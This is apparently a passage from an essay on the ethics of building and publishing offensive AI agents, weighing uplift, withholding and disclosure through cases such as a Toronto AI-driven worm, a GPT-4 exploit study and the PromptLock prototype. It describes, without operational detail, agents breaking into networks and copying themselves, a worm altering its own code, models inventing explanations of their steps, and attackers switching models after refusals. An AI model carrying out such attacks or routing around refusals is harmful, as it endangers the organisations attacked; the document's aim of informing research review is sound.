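Misuse can begin after a study has gone as planned, when someone else uses the published results to attack a victim. AISI ended its July 2026 incident by stopping every test run, but researchers have no such way to stop this kind of attack, and they may never hear about it.

Blame is harder to assign when someone else decides to misuse the results. Most people would hold the attacker mainly responsible. Happe and colleagues discuss a stricter view, from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that everyone who contributed to a harmful outcome is responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. They doubt that this is fair to a toolmaker whose safeguards fail because of a later model that nobody could have foreseen. That defence was reasonable in 2023, but it is much weaker for an agent released now, because researchers expect the next models to be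 stronger.

### Dual use and uplift

Research is dual-use if it can serve both defence and attack. For instance, a hospital could use a report on flaws in its booking system to fix them, and a criminal could use the same report to exploit them. Almost all security research is dual-use, so a reviewer can't tell from the label alone whether to worry.

Uplift is how much a result adds to what an attacker could already do. Suppose 10 out of 100 amateur hackers can break into a test network with free tools, and 30 out of 100 can with a new agent. The agent's uplift for amateurs is then 20 percentage points. Experts who already get in every time can't improve their success rate, but the agent may save them time.

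*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines uplift for worms in terms of a hypothetical study. In that study, leading AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An elite one spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control, and works against widely used software. Using a risk model, Halstead and Righetti estimate that this much uplift would add about $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from worms. The estimate is rough because it draws on a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The definition is still a good model for reviewers because it specifies the attackers, the task and the time allowed, and a claim about uplift is hard to check without them.

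Reviewers need to know an attack agent's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what attackers could do without it, for as long as people can download it. Researchers often argue that their prototype is too weak for criminals to use, but this describes only its ability on the day of release. A stronger model can later make the same agent more dangerous, though its uplift may still shrink if the model also lets attackers manage without the agent.

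### How attack agents differ from older tools

Happe and colleagues argue that attack agents differ from older security tools in three ways.

**Agents' actions are unpredictable.** An older scanner works through a fixed list of checks and gives much the same result each time. In an agent, a language model chooses each step and may choose differently on the next run. The model may also make up its explanation of a step afterwards.

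Offensive AI agents have an open-ended impact because they don't depend on any single flaw. A researcher who writes a conventional exploit can delay its release until the flaw is repaired, but an agent's developer has no such repair to wait for. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems.

Anyone can use an offensive AI agent. People used to need long training to attack computers well, and that training usually taught them some professional ethics. Now someone can describe a goal in ordinary language and let the agent carry out the attack.

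None of this is new on its own, as Happe and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that older tools removed one limit while others stayed in place:

| Older tool | What was hard to bound | What still limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual input to find flaws | What it will find | It needs specialist equipment, and its findings do no damage by themselves |
| Network scanner in a power plant | The damage, since fragile equipment may fail | Few people can get access to the plant, and testers agree rules beforehand |
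| Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits | Who can use it | The exploits are a fixed set, and a person picks the target |

With an attack agent, they argue, no such limit remains to make up for the others.

The makers of the 2017 worm NotPetya meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread around the world and, by Halstead and Righetti's estimate, cost about $10 billion. Although its impact was hard to bound, its behaviour was fixed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional worms follow the same plan on every machine, so one patch can stop all the copies. That defence would not work against an agent that adapts at each step. This difference supports Happe and colleagues' argument, though NotPetya also shows that a tool can be disastrous without having all three properties.

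An agent's unpredictability matters less for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because many criminals won't care if it hits the wrong system. Unpredictability can also hurt the attacker. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw all of one attacker's operation because the attacker's agent accidentally put its files online. The number of people who can use these capabilities is also limited, because running a strong open-weight model takes expensive hardware and the makers of closed models watch for abuse.

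Together, the three properties justify stricter treatment of an agent that anyone can download, aim at any target and run with any model, but not of every agent project. A team might restore one of the limits, for example by building an agent that can attack only a purpose-built test network, though it should check how easily someone could remove the restriction. The benefit of stricter treatment also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere.

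### The case for withholding an attack agent

Someone who wants a team to keep its agent private needs to defend four claims:

1. Releasing the agent would let attackers do something they otherwise couldn't do, or couldn't do yet.
2. Some attackers would use it.
3. Defenders would gain less than attackers, or would gain later.
4. Withholding the agent would keep it from attackers for a useful length of time.

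If all four are true, a release makes people less safe on balance, but it might still be worthwhile for other reasons. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) weigh only the effects of publication on security, and warn that the general benefits of open science could outweigh a loss of security.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

The most common objection to withholding is that attackers would soon have an equivalent tool, whatever one team decides. Recent attacks lend this some support. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) examines 585 files that hackers left exposed on a server in Hong Kong in July 2026. The files came from an ongoing attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The hackers had given much of the work to Hermes, an open-source AI agent, and set it to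 act without asking for approval. It explored the ministry's network and searched folders that included personnel records.

The hackers had got into several systems at Thailand's finance ministry. The investigators couldn't tell how the hackers first got in, and saw no sign that data had left the network. The investigators informed the Thai authorities on 15 July. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the attack.

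Hermes is a general-purpose AI agent released in February 2026. By July, more than 140,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed foreign hackers had used AI agents against government agencies that July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the attacker had combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The hackers could adapt general-purpose agents, so they didn't need an attack agent from a research paper.

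A specialised agent might still have been useful. The server in the Thai case also held exploit code for flaws that had been public for years, so these hackers seem to have collected whatever might save them work. The public record is also biased towards careless attackers. Investigators could study the Thai operation because the hackers had left their folders open, and Unit 42 was similarly lucky. A more careful attacker could be using a research prototype undetected.

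A release most helps attackers of intermediate skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use published work but not to produce it themselves. A state intelligence service can build its own agent, and a complete beginner may not be able to run a published one. People who say that attackers would have the tool anyway overlook these differences. Language models are probably widening the zone by helping less skilled people use what they download.

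Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore the argument that another research team will release the same work anyway. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams could each release the same agent, and each expects the other nine to do so, all ten may release it even if every one of them would have preferred that nobody did.

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the model was therefore futile. They showed that replication was possible, but the public got their copy because they chose to publish it, not because its release was inevitable.

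Asking whether the field as a whole should withhold a result is less helpful to a team that knows a rival will publish next week, since withholding would gain only a week. The question is more useful to ethics boards and conferences, because they set precedents that decide for many teams at once. However, research norms don't bind criminals, so Shevlane and Dafoe are right to account for the chance that attackers will develop the tool themselves.

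Even if attackers would eventually build a capability themselves, delaying them by some months can prevent a lot of harm. The best example is the leak of April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed in secret. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms NotPetya and WannaCry, and Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion. If equivalent exploits had been easy to build, the attackers would hardly have needed the NSA's. But these exploits were unusually powerful, and an ordinary attack agent is much easier for attackers to build themselves.

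How much a delay helps depends on how much defenders repair in that time. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) reports that nearly 500 organisations took about 22 days to repair half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but roughly 900 days to repair half of those in Linux and in products from SAP, a supplier of business software. A six-month delay would be ample for the Google and Microsoft flaws, but most of the Linux and SAP flaws would still be open when it ended.

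How long a delay would last is uncertain too. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which is a reasonable first estimate of the delay from withholding a model. The gap may be longer for the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the strongest open-weight model at the time couldn't manage the most difficult levels of an exploit-writing test. The delay is probably shorter for an agent, since it is mostly ordinary software built around somebody else's model, and a competent group might recreate it in weeks.

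### Do attackers use what researchers publish?

There is little direct evidence on attack agents, but researchers have studied published exploit code for years. The Cyentia Institute found exploit code for 6.5% of the flaws published from 2017 to 2020, and signs of real attacks on 3.7%. Both were true of 1.3%. From these figures one can work out how often attackers exploited each group:

| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers exploited |
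|---|---|---|
| Published exploit code | 6.5% | 20% |
| No published exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

Attackers were about eight times as likely to exploit a flaw with published exploit code as one without. Among exploited flaws, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity. When the code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average.

These are correlations, and some of the effect is surely not causal. Researchers prefer to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, and attackers prefer to target the same flaws. Mistakes in the data can also exaggerate the link. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, which affected 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. With this error, attacks would appear to begin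 on the day an exploit is published.

Individual cases provide firmer evidence that attackers copy published exploits. In 2016 the security firm Theori published a working exploit for a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had already patched. Bonderud (2016) reports that Neutrino, a criminal attack kit, soon contained the same code except for a few lines at the start. Akamai's *The Race to Patch* describes attacks on a popular WordPress plug-in in 2023 that began within 24 hours after a proof of concept was published. Patches were available in both cases, but they protected only people who had installed them.

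The best objection is that attackers ignore most of what researchers publish. According to Cyentia's figures, attackers did not exploit 80% of the flaws that had public exploit code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* adds that about two-thirds of observed exploitation involved no known published exploit code, partly because many attacks don't require any.

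A recent study strengthens the objection. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with similar ones that had no access. As the companies with access disclosed more flaws, the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, but the number that attackers exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in exploited flaws, but they rule out a doubling.

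Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, one more exploit makes little difference to them, because they already have more than they can use. This is a decent reason to worry less about publishing individual exploits. It is much less reassuring about attack agents, because an agent supplies the labour that attackers lack to work through the many available flaws and targets.

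### Do defenders gain less, or later?

The Cyentia data doesn't support the argument, often made by people who publish exploit code early, that doing so frightens organisations into patching and helps security firms recognise attacks. Organisations took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw when the exploit came out before the patch, compared with 53 days otherwise. Detection signatures, the patterns that security software uses to spot an attack, appeared a median of 27 days after the patch if the exploit had come first and 4 days after it if the patch had, according to SC Magazine's figures from the same study. Early publication evidently didn't prevent these delays, though it didn't necessarily cause them, since some flaws may be harder to deal with.

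Publishing an attack agent is likely to favour attackers more than publishing an exploit does. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing an ordinary software flaw tends to help defenders, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. They contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher discovered how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key. There was no cheap remedy, since owners would have had to give up master keys. Attack agents are similarly hard to remedy, because defenders have to strengthen everything an agent might attack.

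Defenders can also run an agent on their own systems and repair the flaws it finds. In Project Glasswing, companies given access to a strong model more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology companies, and their suppliers of fixes didn't slow down. Attackers had not yet found most of the extra flaws. But the project withheld the model from the public, so it is evidence for giving defenders access first, not for releasing an attack tool to everyone. Mosk also found no fall so far in the number of flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, so part of the expected benefit to the public has not yet been observed.

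Giving only selected defenders access disadvantages everyone else. Glasswing's first partners were large American companies, and Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia, whose customers also need secure software. A small hospital is less likely than Microsoft to get privileged access. Even a well-connected company can be denied help. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, cyber safeguards blocked its requests to its preferred closed model, and the company turned to an open-weight one.

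### Can withholding work?

The NSA leak also suggests that a university should hesitate to promise that it can protect an attack agent, since even an intelligence agency couldn't keep its exploits secret. Closed access can also fail without a leak. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work.

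Attackers can also switch to another model when one refuses. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who ran Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while Western AI platforms refused the offensive tasks. The refusals may have delayed this hacker, but they didn't prevent the attacks.

These failures show that withholding is an imperfect barrier, but it can still be useful. Anthropic could detect the 2025 operation because the attackers were using its service, whereas nobody would have been monitoring a downloaded copy. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought it would reduce the risk from worms, although respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months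 was long enough. Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat delay as one of four layers of defence, along with strengthening targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers, which seems about right. A team that withholds its agent gives others time to prepare, and the benefit depends on whether they use it. The team can usually also release some parts and withhold others.

### A rough formula for the harm of a release

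The claims about attackers fit into a simple formula:

added harm = attackers who would use it × monthly rise in each one's chance of success × damage per success × months until they would have had it anyway

A reviewer can compare the result with the losses that defenders avoid because of the release. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a team is considering releasing an attack agent and expects some organisations to avoid $800,000 of losses over the following year by testing themselves with it.

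| | If attackers would need six months | If attackers would need three months |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who would use it | 50 | 50 |
| Monthly rise in each one's chance of success | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Added harm | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| Defenders' gain | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

The agent leads to one extra successful attack a month (50 × 0.02), which costs $200,000. The harm equals the benefit if attackers would have had the agent four months later anyway, and exceeds it if they would have had to wait longer. Halving any other factor would reduce the harm as much as halving this delay, but the delay is usually what people disagree about when they say that someone else would build the agent.

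In the example, attackers would build their own agent in private. If another research team instead published one after three months, defenders would get it then too. The early release would give defenders only three months of benefit, worth $200,000 if the benefit builds up evenly over the year, against $600,000 of added harm, so withholding would again be the better choice. The prospect of someone else publishing soon therefore justifies a release less than people tend to assume, because it reduces the release's benefit as well as its harm.

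Real estimates would be ranges, and with these numbers an estimate of "three to six months" would be too wide to give an answer. A team could still use the formula to decide what to investigate. For example, it could ask a few skilled outsiders to recreate the agent from the paper alone and time them.

An average figure for damage can also leave out a rare disaster. If the release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of another attack as costly as NotPetya, the expected harm would rise by $1 million, which is more than the defenders' gain. Nobody can reliably estimate a chance that small. For an agent that can spread by itself, a reviewer should therefore consider the worst plausible use separately, and not approve a release based on the average case alone.

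## What a proof of concept shows and what it does not

Much of the benefit of building an attack agent comes from changing people's minds. A working example may persuade a government to act or a company to spend more on security, but only if it proves something they had doubted. Researchers and journalists often treat a single demonstration as proof of several claims.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

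Suppose the hospital team's agent breaks into its copy of the booking system. The team might report that an AI agent can do this, that it does so reliably, that it would get into the live system too, or that criminals will soon be doing the same. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It is possible | One well-documented success, with a record of any human help |
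| It works this often | Many attempts under stated conditions, with the failures counted |
| It would work against defended targets | Tests on realistic systems, with security software running and staff watching |
| Attackers will do it | Signs that attackers are trying, or good reason to think it suits them better than what they do now |

One success shows that something is possible, provided nobody quietly steered the agent, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. A success rate applies only to targets like those in the test, and the hospital's copy had no security staff looking after it.

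A laboratory experiment cannot establish what attackers will do, because that depends on their goals and the other methods available to them. Burglars could learn to pick locks, but many break a window instead. Attackers might also adopt a method that rarely works if they lose nothing when it fails.

### The Toronto worm experiment

By early 2026, public debate was mostly about the largest closed models, and several published evaluations had found small open-weight models too weak to be a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues, the University of Toronto team behind the AI-driven worm, doubted this. They wanted to know whether a small, free model could drive a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it reaches. Earlier studies had shown AI agents breaking into networks, and malicious instructions copying themselves between AI email assistants, but not a worm of this kind.

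The researchers simulated a company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and cut it off from the internet. They released the worm from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and did this 15 times. The worm could alter its own code, so they didn't rely on its logs alone and checked separately which machines it controlled. The averages were:

| Measure | Result |
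|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines the worm took control of | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines it copied itself to | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Break-in attempts that succeeded | 44% |
| Time to reach half the network | About 5 days |

Most attempts failed, usually because the model chose a sensible attack but made a mistake writing it. The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept trying.

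The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) after reading public information about the flaws. For two of the three, that information included instructions for the attack. The result is good evidence that a worm could quickly use a newly published attack, but not that it could invent one.

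### What the experiment supports

The experiment is strong evidence that such a worm is possible, but the evidence for one part of the claim is less direct than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a worm that runs on stolen computing power, which would make each new infection free for the attacker. In the main seven-day runs, the researchers supplied the computing power themselves so that they could run several copies of the network at once. They tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. It is reasonable to infer that the worm could spread while running on stolen computing power, but the main runs did not test this.

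The success rates apply to one network. Across 15 runs, chance changed the number of machines reached by about 3 either way, but more runs on that network would not show what would happen on a different company's network.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about defended targets, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They had planted at least one weakness on every machine. They ran no antivirus software, active firewalls or other software to detect an intruder, and every machine could reach every other. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

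share of machines infected = share with a weakness the worm can reach × share of those it manages to infect × share where nobody stops it first

The Toronto team measured the middle term, about 62% in a week, and set the other two to 100%. If only 20% of a real company's machines had a weakness within reach, and defenders stopped half of the attacks, the worm would infect about 6% of the machines (0.2 × 0.62 × 0.5), and probably fewer, because there would be fewer copies to repeat the attacks. The 20% and 50% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even 6% could be a disaster if it included the machine that holds the backups.

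The university's publicity overstated the paper's results. U of T Engineering News announced that the worm "can seize control of an entire network", but on average it controlled 70% of a network, and that network had no defences. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, told the university's reporters that "no system is immune". He may be right, but the experiment didn't test this claim, because it included no system that could plausibly have been immune. An official who read only the announcement could easily think that the team had tested the worm against real defences.

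### Whom the team consulted and what it withheld

Before releasing the paper, Guan and colleagues sought advice from several university offices. They also shared their findings with Canadian science, security and defence bodies, and asked how to publish without helping attackers. They say these conversations shaped how they contained the worm, who could access it, and what they published.

This was more consultation than most academic projects get. But the team has not named the government bodies or published their advice, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had reservations. Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, was a partner in one of the grants that funded the work. The paper discloses this, and it isn't improper, but readers would want to know whether the agency was among the bodies consulted. Papernot started the project, handled the consultations and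 wrote the ethics statement, which concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks. Someone with less at stake should at least have written a second opinion.

The public version of the paper omits the agent's internal design, the tools it used, some experimental details and the name of the model. The researchers considered how much other scientists would need each detail to understand the threat.

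The university plans to give vetted researchers the code only for defensive work, under a usage agreement. The team also promised to release the test network and document its containment practices so that other groups could test their own agents more safely.

The lab justified going public by arguing that criminals and states were probably doing similar research, so "not disclosing these findings would be unethical". Part of this ethical case depends on what attackers will do, which the experiment could not test.

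### How outside experts reacted

Security experts seemed to disagree sharply about the worm, but they were mostly discussing different claims.

Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit institute for AI security, told Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, that the worm was "bigger than Mythos". He was impressed that a small free model could now direct a worm, which is a claim about what is possible. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but was not on the team, told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that it was a "wake-up call". None of the experts these reporters interviewed doubted that the worm had worked in the laboratory.

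The doubts were about whether the worm would go unnoticed on defended networks. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems tend to be clumsy and do odd things that set off alarms. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, told Goldman that a worm like this would have to move very large model files around a network, which security teams could notice. He expects that advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. Neither objection contradicts the paper, because the researchers did not test the worm against anyone looking for it.

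Opinions about attackers varied most and had the least evidence behind them. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, one security chief was willing to assume that attackers were already building something similar. Another, Trevor Horwitz, thought it far from certain that such a worm would appear soon, and expected attackers to use AI to improve individual parts of an attack.

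The record so far fits Horwitz's view better. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google's threat analysts reported in May 2026 the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that they believed criminals had developed with AI's help, and a criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale. Together with the state-backed espionage that Anthropic detected in 2025, this case shows that serious attackers use AI when it saves them work, but not that they want a worm, which is harder to aim and stop than an agent they run themselves.

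### Can readers check the result?

Readers can check some of the paper's claims. For example, its introduction states that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, a figure TechTarget repeated. But the worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses identified, gives 73.8%. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusions, but anyone can find it because the researchers published the underlying numbers. They also list the weaknesses on each machine, so an expert can judge how hard the targets were.

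Nobody outside the project can rerun the experiment, so readers have to trust that the researchers described all the help they gave the worm and that the details they removed wouldn't change the interpretation.

Leaving out the model's name is probably the most harmful omission. The researchers wanted to correct a belief about small open-weight models in general, and a single unnamed example can't show how many other models have the same ability. Without the name, other laboratories can't test whether newer versions are more dangerous. An attacker could try several popular models, so withholding the name may not delay misuse by much. The argument for withholding the agent's design is much stronger, because the team attributes most of the agent's success to the software around the model, which would be harder for someone else to reproduce.

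In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had AI agents write exploits for a flaw in software called QuickJS. He went to the other extreme and published all his code and the agents' raw output, so both sceptics and criminals can repeat the work. Publishing everything is easier to defend for exploits of one flaw, which a patch can stop, than for a general-purpose worm.

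In September 2026, Papernot complained that with AI companies "we're relying on trust instead of proof" and recommended independent evaluations, according to Pinto (2026), in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. It would be fair to hold his own paper to the same standard, and this wouldn't require publishing the code. Researchers from another university or a government laboratory could run the worm in Toronto's isolated network, with full access to the design, and report whether they get the same figures. Financial auditors do much the same when they confirm a company's accounts without publishing its invoices. The planned vetting process would be a natural way to arrange this, as long as the outside evaluators were free to publish a negative result.

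Independent work can also make a claim that something is possible more credible without revealing anything about the original system. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which appeared the same year as the Toronto paper, gives further reason to believe that an AI agent can break into a machine and copy itself there. But a success rate applies to a specific worm and network, so no other team's experiment can confirm that the Toronto worm reaches 62% of its network.

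### GPT-4 and known flaws, 2024

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when researchers withhold the details of an attack agent. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents from the University of Illinois on 15 publicly known flaws, in copies of the software that nobody else was using. A "one-day" flaw is one that has been made public but that some users have not yet patched. The agent based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had these results:

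| Measure | Success |
|---|---|
| Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts, with an official description | 87% (13 of 15) |
| Single attempts, with the description | 40% |
| Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts, without the description | 7% (1 of 15) |

Nine other models and two standard security scanners scored zero. The scanners were a weak comparison, since several of the flaws were of a kind they weren't designed to handle.

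The abstract features the 87% success rate within five attempts. The figure is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent usually succeeded on a single attempt, when it did so only 40% of the time. The 87% may matter more to an attacker who can try five times for about $18, but a defender who hopes to notice failed attempts should care about the 40%.

The researchers told OpenAI about their work before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts, the written instructions they gave the model. They agreed but offered to share the prompts on request. In the same paper, they say they can't explain why another team's agent did worse, because that team had not released its details either.

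Ten days later, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a detailed criticism, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), which pointed out that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the official US database. The Stack reported his conclusion that GPT-4 was combining existing material and had not shown a new ability to analyse flaws and attack them. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. He could not check what the Illinois agent had done because the researchers had released neither their code nor the model's output.

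Rohlf was right that the paper didn't establish a new ability. But his title overstates this, because a break-in harms a company whether the agent wrote the exploit or found it online. The experiment did support the modest claim that an agent could carry out known attacks on unpatched software with little human help.

The researchers could have settled most of the dispute without revealing any prompts by running the agent again with web search turned off and publishing the success rate. Researchers who withhold their methods should expect to do more of these control experiments themselves, because nobody else can do them.

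Later work gave more support to the paper's prediction than to its evidence. In June 2024 some of the same researchers (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues) tested teams of agents on 14 real flaws that the agents had to find themselves. They report in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that these teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs. Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model produced 8 working exploits by itself. Epoch AI concludes from several independent tests that the leading models can now find flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems.

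None of this makes the 2024 experiment better evidence. A reviewer who accepted Rohlf's criticism would have been right about the paper but badly wrong to assume that AI agents would stay weak. Withholding the prompts probably made little difference in the long run, since much stronger models arrived within two years.

### A prototype mistaken for criminal malware

A proof of concept can also be mistaken for evidence that attackers are already using the technique. In August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET's analysts had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine.

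Researchers at New York University had built the program as a prototype for a paper called *Ransomware 3.0*, to find out whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from beginning to end. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and nothing in the upload identified it as academic work. ESET updated its account when the researchers contacted the company.

ESET said in its first announcement that PromptLock appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished, and that nobody had seen it used in an attack. Many headlines left this out, and for about a week people cited a university experiment as evidence of what criminals were doing, although it had shown only that such an attack was possible in a laboratory.

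The researchers could easily have prevented the mistake by labeling the program with the university's name and a telephone number, or by warning the main security companies before uploading it. A reviewer should ask for such a label on any malicious program that might leave the laboratory, even for a harmless purpose such as a scan. An analyst who found the program would then know whom to call, although someone who stole it could remove the label.

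In July 2026, about eleven months after the PromptLock false alarm, criminals did carry out a ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. A security team that rearranged its priorities in August 2025 because of PromptLock was still acting on a mistake, and false alarms of this kind make people slower to believe the next report.

### Which decision would the result change?

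Reviewers can learn a lot about a proposed attack agent by asking the team which decision the result might change and who would make it. "Raising awareness" is too vague an answer. A good answer would be that a government is deciding whether to test small open-weight models for hacking ability and currently sees no need to.

The Toronto project does fairly well on this test. Evaluators had been dismissing small models partly because they tested them with little supporting software, and the worm gave them a strong reason to change their methods. It is less clear that the result should change what an ordinary company does. The experts interviewed by TechTarget and Goldman recommended patching, better passwords and dividing networks, all of which they would have recommended a year earlier. Papernot said in September that the necessary steps were mostly known already. The worm may still have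 helped security managers get bigger budgets, which is a real benefit but hard to weigh against the risk of building it.

The test also shows which claim the researchers need to prove. If a government would start testing small models as soon as it knew that a worm was possible, the team doesn't need a high success rate and shouldn't spend months pursuing one. If a hospital is deciding whether its current defences are enough, a demonstration on undefended machines is nearly useless.

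### Would a less dangerous demonstration do as well?

If the result would change a decision, the reviewer should ask whether a less dangerous demonstration would change it too. The Toronto researchers applied this test when they left out any means of hiding, because they could show that the threat was credible without it. Fang and colleagues reduced the danger by using copies of the software, which did not weaken their result.

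The Toronto team could have gone further by building an agent that breaks into machines but can't copy itself, and having the test network start a new agent on each machine the first one broke into. The team had already made a similar substitution by supplying the computing power. It could have tested copying separately, on a single machine. Those results would have supported nearly the same conclusion about small models, and the team would not have had a complete worm to guard.

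The best argument for building the full worm is that the team wanted to know whether the parts would work together. Systems often fail where their parts meet, so a sceptical official could have dismissed separate tests. The persistence of the worm's copies also mattered a great deal, although the separate tests would have shown most of that too. Those tests would probably have persuaded evaluators to take small models seriously, but perhaps would not have got the attention of governments. A reviewer could reasonably have asked the team to try the safer, separate tests first, and to build the full worm only if those tests failed to persuade the intended audience.

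Evidence about defended networks is harder to get safely. To find out whether a worm could get past alert defenders, someone would have to build one that hides, and that worm would be far more useful to a criminal. A live test like the one Lin and colleagues ran on a university network, with the owner's agreement and people watching, can answer part of the question with an agent that doesn't spread. It may be better to leave the rest unproven and say so, since defenders can prepare for a worm that might get past them without anyone building one.

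Both tests work best before the project starts. The Toronto team was in touch with Canadian security and defence bodies before it published. A team with such contacts could ask them at the outset what they believe and what evidence would change their minds. If they are already convinced, the team can spend its time on defences. If a smaller experiment would convince them, the team should run that instead.

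## Telling those who can fix the problem first

The Toronto team had to work out whom to tell about its worm, because no procedure exists for reporting a new kind of attacker. Someone who finds a flaw in a single product has an easier decision, because security researchers now mostly agree on whom to tell and how long to wait, after arguing about it for some thirty years.

### How coordinated disclosure works

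Suppose the hospital team's agent finds a flaw in the booking software. The team would usually proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that would let someone else reproduce it.
2. It sends the report privately to the vendor, here the software company.
3. The vendor checks the report, and the two sides agree on a publication date. The team also sets a deadline, after which it will publish with or without a fix.
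4. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the team can bring in a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
5. The vendor writes, tests and releases the fix.
6. The team publishes the details, often after leaving customers some time to install the fix.

The usual time limits vary:

| Organisation | Time from report to publication |
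|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days |
| Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products | 90 days, or 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets the deadline |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them | 120 days |

Project Zero allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

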